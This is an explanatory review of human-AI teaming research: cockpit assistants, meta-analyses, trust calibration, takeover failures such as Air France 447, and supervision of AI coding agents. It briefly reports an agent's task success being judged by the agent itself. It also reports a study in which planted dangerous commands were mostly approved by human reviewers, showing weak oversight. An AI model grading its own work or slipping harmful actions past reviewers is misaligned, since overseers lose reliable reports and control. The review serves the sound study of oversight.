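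Brand and Schulte also report that the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. These are the most striking benefits claimed for any of the German systems, but they are hard to confirm because no crew flew without the associate. A pilot who had forgotten the landing gear might still have remembered it in the last few seconds, and a pilot who knows that the machine will lower it may check less carefully.

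*Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) compared missions commanded with and without a planning assistant, which pointed out missing scouting tasks and proposed new plans. Eight German Army pilots took turns as commander of a simulated transport helicopter with three uncrewed aircraft scouting ahead. Each commanded one mission with the assistant and one without.

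The assistant made no significant difference to the three measures of scouting performance, which were how long the helicopter flew over unphotographed ground, how far ahead of it the photographs were taken, and how old they were when it arrived. It also did not significantly change overall workload, though the commanders reported less time pressure with it (8.3 per cent of the scale against 13.7). They knew more accurately what the uncrewed aircraft were doing, although their knowledge was very good even without the assistant.

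Even the lower time pressure is uncertain. Testing six aspects of workload separately at the usual 5 per cent level gives about a one in four chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Also, all the missions with the assistant took place over southern Germany and all those without it over northern Germany, and the flying pilot's own assistant was in a different mode. Either difference could have affected the results. But time pressure also fell in the American trial, which makes the effect somewhat more likely to be real.

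The pilots rated small suggestions more highly than large ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave advice about a single scouting task an average of 1.7 for making sense and 1.2 for improving efficiency. Proposals for a complete new plan, which only four pilots rated, averaged 0.3 and 0. Opinions of these plans varied widely, partly because some included strange detours.

### Better than the person, or better than both

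Comparing an operator's performance with and without an associate tests whether the pair does better than the person alone. A stricter test is whether the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. If the machine alone would do best, adding the operator makes the result worse, even if the operator does better with the machine than without it. None of the cockpit associates could fly a whole mission alone, so their developers could use only the first test.

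Planning can be separated from flying, however, and Strenzke compared plans made jointly with plans made by the machine alone. Whenever the commander gave the uncrewed aircraft new tasks, two copies of the planner ran in the background. One kept the commander's tasks and completed the plan around them, while the other ignored them and planned from scratch.

Over 395 planning requests, the machine-only plans were better by the planner's own score, which it was designed to minimize. The best plans averaged 9 when the machine worked alone and 4,542 when it had to include the commander's tasks. The machine alone also found its first plan slightly sooner, in 12.8 seconds on average compared with 14.2.

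But the commanders could not change how the planner calculated costs. The calculation treated the threats' locations as known, so the planner sent as many aircraft as possible along the main route. The commanders usually sent two along the main route and one along an alternative, in case the main one turned out to be dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can be sensible. Suppose that sending all three aircraft along the main route leads to a loss of 10 if the route is safe and 100 if it is not, while splitting them leads to losses of 15 and 40 in the same two cases. If p is the probability of danger, the expected losses are 10 + 90p and 15 + 25p, so splitting the aircraft is better whenever p is above 5/65, or about 0.08. A planner that sets p to zero will always score the commander's choice as a mistake.

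*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the evidence on both measures. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 in favour of the pair means that an average performer with AI does about as well as someone at the 74th percentile of those without it.

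| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of making decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | 0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The loss was concentrated in decisions, such as classifying an image or making a forecast. Creative tasks, which supplied only about a tenth of the results, showed a gain small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the results for creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

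Two experiments in the review illustrate how the pair's performance depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds from pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

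The hotel result is consistent with people choosing between their own answer and the AI's without being able to tell which was right. If they followed the AI 78 per cent of the time, they would be right in 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55, or about 69 per cent of cases. Choosing this way on the bird task would give between 73 and 81 per cent. The actual result was 90 per cent, so people must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. If human and AI errors were independent, at least one of the two would have been right in 1 − 0.19 × 0.27, or about 95 per cent of cases, so 90 per cent was close to the best possible result.

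The experiments behind these averages ended before AI agents were in wide use, and in most of them the AI gave an answer that a person accepted or changed. That arrangement is closer to the lower levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to work with an associate.

### People working with AI agents

Researchers can apply the stricter standard more easily to an AI agent than to a cockpit associate, because the agent can often finish a task alone. *Collaborative Gym*, by Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), lets a person and an agent work on the same material at the same time, and either can act or send a message without waiting for a turn. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing tables of data and writing the related-work section of a paper.

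Real users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous agents in 86 per cent of cases for travel planning, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for related work. Collaboration may have helped most with travel because a plan has to suit the traveller, and an agent working alone cannot take account of preferences the traveller has not stated.

These percentages cover only sessions that delivered a result. If the autonomous agent always finished but the pair finished only 80 per cent of the time, a win rate of 66 per cent among finished sessions would mean that the pair gave the better result in about 53 per cent of all sessions. The percentages also compare the pair only with the agent alone, so they do not show whether the person would have done better without the agent.

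In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,310 people to work on advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent that could chat, edit text and generate images. People with an AI partner produced 60 per cent more per person than those with a human partner. Because their teams had one human instead of two, a person and an agent together produced about 80 per cent as much as two people.

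Teams with an agent wrote better text, while teams of two people produced better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements online, where they received about five million views. Better text and better images both attracted more clicks, and the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. A company that pays for each hour of work would probably prefer the teams with an agent. But the experiment did not compare these teams with a person or an agent working alone, so it does not show whether the two do better together than either would alone.

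*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In it, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19 per cent longer when AI tools were allowed than when they were not. They had expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed the tools had cut it by 20 per cent.

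The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer occur. The programmers' mistaken impression still matters for the cockpit trials, because almost all the favourable evidence there comes from users' own judgements. A task can feel easier and still take longer, because reading and correcting a draft requires less continuous effort than writing one.

OpenAI has reported that in its own research work, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, September 2026). If those tasks would have failed without it, the agents alone would have completed fewer than half as many.

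This suggests that the pair did better than the agent alone on long tasks. However, the figure covers only successes, and there is no rate for staff working without agents. It also counts interventions regardless of how long they took, so restarting a stalled program in a minute and rethinking the whole experiment would each count as one.

### What goes with a gain and what with a loss

Collaboration most clearly helps when each party contributes something the other lacks. The commanders knew that an apparently safe route might hide a threat, travellers know what they like, and the people in the bird experiment recognised some species that the AI confused. The pilots in the Delft helicopter simulator could have seen better routes, but often missed them when the display proposed another. An operator's knowledge helps only if the operator uses it, and the operator must also recognise when the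 machine is right.

People and machines may collaborate better on creative work because they can divide it. A person can keep an agent's text and replace its picture, which Ju and Aral's results suggest would have been sensible. A single yes-or-no decision can't be divided, and a person who overrules a more accurate machine without good reason makes the result less accurate. The German pilots' preference for advice about single tasks fits this pattern, since they could take one suggestion without accepting the whole plan.

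The machine also has to save more time than the operator spends on it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the operator has to do the task by hand as well. The expected time with the agent is 20 + 60 × (1 − s) minutes, where s is its success rate, so it saves time when s is above one third. If harder checking raises the 20 minutes to 40, s has to be above two thirds. Experienced people working on familiar material are the most likely to lose time, because they would have been quick without help.

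This balance changes as machines improve. Suppose a new model in the bird experiment identifies 95 per cent of the birds correctly. People who still decided every case and got 90 per cent right, as before, would now do worse than the machine alone. They could still improve on its result by checking only the species they know it confuses.

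## When the operator should rely on the machine

Reliance is a behaviour, which means acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it. Trust is different. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. A pilot may follow a route planner they distrust because there is no time to plan by hand, or may trust the planner but plan by hand to stay in practice.

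Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in doing the task alone. Researchers therefore have to measure trust and reliance separately, usually by giving operators a questionnaire about trust and recording what they do to measure reliance. The helicopter pilots who left every display function on in the 1998 trials relied on the associate, but this alone does not show that they trusted it.

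### Too much reliance and too little

In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, for example by failing to monitor it, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without considering the effects on the people who work with it.

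The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after a case of misuse. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had frayed, so the autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide. The display did not make this change obvious, and the officers trusted the display instead of using lookouts and other navigation aids. Damage and lost revenue came to $7 million. Early collision warning systems in airliners had the opposite problem, because they gave so many false alarms that pilots often disregarded them.

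One kind of failure can cause another. If a designer makes an alarm too sensitive without considering the crew's workload, the crew learns to ignore it. Urging them to trust it more would not help, because they are usually right to doubt it.

### What trust is based on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust can rest on. For a route planner, they would be:

- Performance, or what the machine does. The pilot considers how often the planner has found good routes.
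- Process, or how the machine works. A planner that treats weather forecasts as certain is a poor guide among fast-growing storms, even if its record is excellent.
- Purpose, or why somebody built the machine. A planner designed to save fuel may be the wrong one to follow when a passenger has a heart attack.

Trust based only on a machine's past performance fails when conditions change, because that performance was observed under the old conditions. A pilot who also understands how the planner works can anticipate that it will do badly in a new kind of weather.

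Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is. Lee and See add that trust should distinguish between situations the machine handles well and those it handles less well. A pilot may correctly expect a planner to be right 85 per cent of the time on average, but this does not help the pilot decide whether to follow today's route.

Experience does not always correct mistaken trust. In one experiment, people's trust declined while they used a system whose reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent. In a second, trust increased when reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent. People who first use an assistant when it is unreliable may continue to underuse it after it improves.

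### What it is worth to tell good advice from bad

Invented numbers can illustrate how reliance affects results. Suppose a machine's advice is right in 85 per cent of cases. Working alone, the operator would be right in 80 per cent of those cases and 60 per cent of the rest, or 77 per cent overall (0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 60). The operator reviews each piece of advice and, if they reject it, decides alone.

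| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Pair is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 85% |
| 0% | 100% | 77% |
| 95% | 40% | 88% |
| 60% | 40% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the third row, the pair does better than the machine alone, although the operator still accepts most of the wrong advice. Cases with correct advice contribute 0.85 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80), or about 84 percentage points, including those where the operator rejects the advice but still finds the right answer. Cases with wrong advice add 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60, or about 4 points.

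In the fourth row, the operator rejects the same share of wrong advice, but the pair does worse than the machine alone. This operator also rejects 40 per cent of the correct advice, so the rejections are no better than chance.

For the pair to beat the machine, the errors the operator corrects must outnumber the errors the operator introduces. If r is the share of wrong advice rejected and f the share of correct advice rejected, this requires

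0.15 × 0.60 × r > 0.85 × 0.20 × f

so r has to be at least 1.9 times f. If the machine were right in 97 per cent of cases and the operator's chances stayed the same, r would have to be almost 11 times f. As machines improve, operators have to become much more selective about when to overrule them.

The example treats all errors as equally serious. If following wrong advice could destroy the aircraft and an unnecessary detour would only waste fuel, a pilot might sensibly reject more advice than these thresholds suggest.

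### How a proposal steers the operator

The example also treats the operator's judgement as independent of the machine's advice, but advice can change how a person looks at the problem. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool to reroute flights around bad weather.

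In the first version, pilots sketched routes themselves and the computer worked out fuel, arrival times and recommended altitudes. The second could also suggest a route that met the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. The third did all this and automatically proposed a route at the start of each case. Ten pilots used each version, and all worked through the same four cases.

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The computer's proposed route went east, between two severe storms that could grow together. It was a poor route, but the computer did not account for this risk because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

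| Pilots out of 10 who | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the computer's route in case 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Worked out routes in more than one general direction in case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chose the poor eastern route in case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out routes in more than one general direction in case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The difference between one pilot and four in case 3 is too small to be conclusive. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30. Case 1 provides stronger evidence that suggestions influenced pilots, because the differences in route were statistically significant. But the computer's route in that case was reasonable, so following it was not a mistake.

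Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for the poor choices. Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic proposal in case 3 worked out other routes. Several rejected the western route because of turbulence near its end, without comparing the two routes as a whole. They then accepted the eastern one by default. One of them later told the researchers he would have preferred to go west.

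Sketching a route made pilots look at different information. To choose the next leg in case 1, they had to enlarge the map, and could then see how close the shorter route came to the storm. Many then allowed for error in the forecast and chose a wider detour. Most pilots with a computer-generated route checked it on the national map and thought it looked fine. The researchers had also overlooked the possibility that forecast uncertainty would matter in case 1.

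Sketching had drawbacks too. In case 2, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and taking 8 minutes longer than on the northern route. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. In case 3, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than on the better western route. A designer who removed suggestions to prevent over-reliance would lose these benefits.

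The researchers later added 27 airline dispatchers to the study. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, concluded that an early suggestion can affect both how people assess the situation and how they compare solutions. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the machine may already have influenced which facts they consider.

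### Good manners and misplaced trust

How a machine delivers advice can also change how much people trust it. Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested this with 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. The participants flew and managed fuel by hand while a computer advised them on diagnosing engine faults. Its advice was correct for either 6 or 8 out of 10 faults.

The experiment varied the machine's etiquette, meaning how it interrupted participants. With good etiquette, the machine gave five seconds' warning, stayed silent if the participant was already making the check it would have requested, and waited for each check to finish before requesting another. With poor etiquette, it interrupted without warning, told participants to do things they were already doing, and pressed them to move on.

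Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the advice was more reliable (p < 0.01) and when etiquette was good (p < 0.05). With good etiquette and 60 per cent reliability, they did almost as well as with poor etiquette and 80 per cent reliability. Their trust ratings followed a similar pattern.

Operators got better results when the machine was more polite, so designers have reason to make machines polite. But politeness did not make the advice more accurate, so the higher trust was not a sign that operators could better judge when to rely on the machine. An operator who trusts a machine because it is polite may follow it too readily when it is wrong.

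It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from courtesy and how much from letting people finish a diagnosis. To check this, the researchers gave four other participants general reminders instead of specific instructions. The timing of the reminders made no significant difference, but a test with only four people could easily miss a real difference.

A later experiment, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), used the same two reliability levels and also varied how critical the task was. A thesis that appears to describe the same experiment found that bad etiquette produced better performance in some conditions, so good etiquette is not a dependable substitute for accuracy.

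### Why operators want no surprises

At the 1994 workshop in Cambridge, aircrew had two conditions for accepting an electronic crew member, neither of them about how often the machine is right. As Taylor and Reising summarised them, the machine had to give the crew "no surprises" and the crew always had to be in charge.

A predictable machine can be more useful than a more accurate one because the operator can better tell when to rely on it. Suppose one route planner is right on 85 per cent of flights, with errors that follow no visible pattern. A second planner is right on only 80 per cent. It is always right in settled weather, which covers three quarters of flights, but right only 20 per cent of the time in fast-changing weather. A pilot who is right 70 per cent of the time in fast-changing weather can use the second planner in settled weather and plan the other flights by hand. Together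 they are right on 92.5 per cent of flights (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 70), compared with 85 per cent for a pilot who always follows the first planner.

A predictable machine needs less watching, so pilots might reasonably prefer one that is slightly less accurate but leaves them more attention for flying.

Laboratory studies have generally found that reliability and competence matter most for trust in automation. Among railway signallers who worked with real automation, however, understanding it mattered more. Signallers use the same system every day, so they can learn how it behaves and where it needs help. People in a short experiment have little chance to do this.

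### Explanations, stated confidence and forced checking

Explanations can make bad advice more convincing, though they might also help operators recognise it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people who answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations were inconsistent.

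Explanations can make the operator and machine more accurate together if the operator often rejects correct advice, but less accurate if the operator already accepts most of it. In the earlier example, suppose explanations raise the acceptance of correct advice from 95 to 99 per cent but lower the rejection of wrong advice from 40 to 20 per cent. The pair's accuracy falls from about 88 to 87 per cent. If explanations instead raise the acceptance of correct advice from 60 to 80 per cent, with the same change for wrong advice, accuracy rises from about 82 to 83 per cent.

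A machine can also display its confidence level. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging which answers were likely to be right when the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence.

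The machine's confidence is useful if it separates easy cases from hard ones. Suppose the machine in the example marks 30 per cent of its advice as uncertain, and is right in 60 per cent of those cases and about 96 per cent of the others. The operator alone would be right in 72 per cent of the uncertain cases. If the operator decides those and accepts the machine's advice on the rest, the pair is right in about 89 per cent of all cases. That is slightly better than the 88 per cent in the earlier example, and the operator examines only 30 per cent of the cases.

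Forced checking makes the operator think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried several methods, such as asking people to decide before they saw the machine's recommendation or making them wait for it. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced it most, which makes it hard to persuade people to use them.

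Layton and colleagues suggested a less intrusive form of checking for flight planning. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot had to compare them. It could also leave out any route that passed close to developing weather, or warn the pilot about it. They cautioned that pilots might still consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one.

### Fewer approvals by experienced users

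AI coding agents can provide far more records of reliance than cockpit trials. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the study that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles, but the increase is only about four turns in a hundred.

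Anthropic gives other possible explanations. The product asks for approval by default, so some users may take time to change a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, leaving a group that was more willing to rely on it from the start.

Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence for better calibration. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less makes sense when the agent succeeds more often. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may have become better at giving it instructions.

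Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to carry out an action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, and it gives users a chance to change what they asked for. The high approval rate for actions does not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too.

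To measure how well people check these requests, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Because most testers approved the dangerous command even early on, reducing the number of requests would not be enough to make this kind of checking reliable.

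Anthropic published these results to justify letting software review most actions, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The drop after 50 requests fits growing complacency, but testers who got that far may have been approving requests quickly from the start.

Researchers cannot tell from approval and interruption rates alone whether users have become better at judging when to rely on the agent or have become complacent. They would also need to know how often the agent made serious mistakes and which ones users caught.

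| What to measure | Sign of better calibration | Sign of complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that users catch | The share holds steady or rises with experience | The share falls |
| Work that users leave unsupervised | Mostly tasks where mistakes are rare or easy to undo | Risky and routine tasks alike |
| Interruptions that prevent serious mistakes | They keep pace with the number of mistakes | Users step in mainly after the damage |
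| Supervision when the agent becomes less reliable | Users check more closely | Users check as little as before |

For example, suppose two users each have 40 routine sessions and 60 difficult ones, and each leaves 40 sessions unsupervised. The agent makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of routine sessions and 10 per cent of difficult ones. If the first user leaves only the routine sessions unsupervised, those sessions will contain an average of 0.4 serious mistakes. If the second user chooses sessions at random, the average is 2.56, more than six times as many, even though both users approve automatically at the same rate.

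A rising interruption rate can be just as ambiguous. If the agent makes mistakes in 10 per cent of a new user's turns, the user could catch half of them by interrupting 5 per cent of turns. If an experienced user's harder tasks raise the error rate to 20 per cent, that user could catch at most 45 per cent of the mistakes by interrupting 9 per cent of turns. The experienced user would interrupt almost twice as often but miss a larger share of the mistakes.

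The most revealing measure may be how people adjust their supervision when the agent's reliability changes. Researchers could compare how closely the same people check the agent on a familiar project and on one where it makes more mistakes. Well-calibrated users would check more on the second project once there were signs of trouble. Users who had stopped paying attention, or had lost the skill to recognise bad code, would check no more than before.

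## What happens when the operator has to take over

Operators who rely on a machine still have to take over when it fails or meets a case it cannot handle. By then they may be out of practice and have only a rough idea of what the machine was doing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this problem arises because designers see the operator as unreliable, automate as many tasks as they can, and leave the rest to the operator.

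### The hardest cases and the least practice

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant deals with 1,000 disturbances a year by hand, 20 of them difficult. A new control system then handles the 980 easy ones. The operator still has to deal with the 20 difficult ones, but without the routine work that kept their skills fresh.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how operators lose skill without practice. An experienced operator who could once bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions starts to overshoot and make it swing back and forth, as a novice does. The operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own misjudged action. Yet takeovers tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

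Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and observing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

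Operators cannot realistically stay prepared by watching the machine closely, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

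Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how often takeovers fail. Her argument applies only where a person has to take over. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so cockpit designers often have to depend on the crew. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

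### From noticing to acting

To take over, the operator has to notice that the machine needs help, understand the situation, decide what to do and act.

A machine can delay the first step by compensating for a growing fault. For example, a control system might keep opening a valve to make up for a leak, so the readings look normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, whose crew relied on the autopilot after an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet.

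The second step suffers when operators have not been making the decisions themselves. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had worked with full automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide once they were on their own. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working through the information to passively receiving it. This suggests that just displaying more data would not have solved the problem.

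In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people drove an automated car at 70 miles per hour and took back control when asked, with no emergency. They typically needed about four and a half seconds, or about six if they had been reading, but the slowest response took more than 25 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in four and a half seconds and almost 800 metres in 25, so a warning timed for the typical driver would come far too late for some.

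Drivers usually respond faster in an emergency, but a fast response is not always a good one. Researchers generally measure takeover time up to the moment the driver brakes, steers or switches off the automation, and a driver can do any of these before understanding the traffic.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 completed the first step almost immediately but never the second. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air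 at too steep an angle.

One of the co-pilots took control at once but pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet the crew never recognised the stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to make sense of a situation he had not seen develop. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

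The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. The crew could therefore think that the right response was causing the problem.

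The airspeed readings were unreliable for only about a minute. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The autopilot normally flew that part of the journey, so this was the kind of gap Bainbridge had described. Crews on other flights lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the abrupt handover made the crash more likely but not inevitable.

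### Handing work back to an operator who looks idle

Miller and Dorneich warn that a machine's help can make the operator look idle. A machine that adapts to the operator's workload can then hand back control at a bad time.

Handing a task back to the operator is most dangerous when the task has become harder while the machine was doing it. Suppose a pilot can manage 80 points of workload, and the machine takes over navigation when navigating takes 25. Storms then build up along the route, and navigating by hand would now take 60. The pilot's other tasks take 40, so the sensors detect a relaxed pilot. If the machine hands navigation back, the pilot's workload jumps to 100, well over the limit of 80.

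A lower threshold for returning tasks prevents rapid switching, but it would not reliably stop the machine from returning a task that overloads the pilot, because the pilot's signals contain no information about the storms. The machine has to add the task's current demand to the pilot's existing workload and keep the task if the total is above 80. It should also allow for the effort of catching up, which will be greatest when the situation has changed most.

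### Evidence that skills fade

Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

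Other explanations remain because the study was observational, and patients were not randomly assigned to procedures with or without AI. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the centres' workload or staffing could have changed. Nineteen experienced doctors took part, so the results may not apply to beginners. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose an ability. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the machine pointing things out, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

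Whether such a decline outweighs the benefit of the machine depends on how often people work without it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 34 per cent of procedures with AI, while their rate without it falls from 28 to 22 per cent. They still find more overall than before if they use AI in more than half of their procedures. A better average is less reassuring for pilots, who may need to fly by hand only a few times in a career, but in very dangerous conditions.

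Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough for learning how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Because no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

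### When review becomes the bottleneck

Programmers who use AI agents face a milder kind of takeover many times a day. An agent writes a change to a program, and the programmer has to understand it well enough to approve it. Agents can write changes faster than people can understand them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that have been accepted into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

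| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated an increase of 1.46 times. They consider the exact size uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much.

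The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. Throughout the period, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, so almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

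There was no sign of a large drop in code quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The researchers also point out that people may have given AI the safer changes. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits and encouraged experiments with them, so its gains in output may be larger than most companies would achieve.

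Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects by AI developers, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that it came from a few very active people. In another sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review.

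Developers also use AI to cope with reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 25 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved most attention. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the volume problem.

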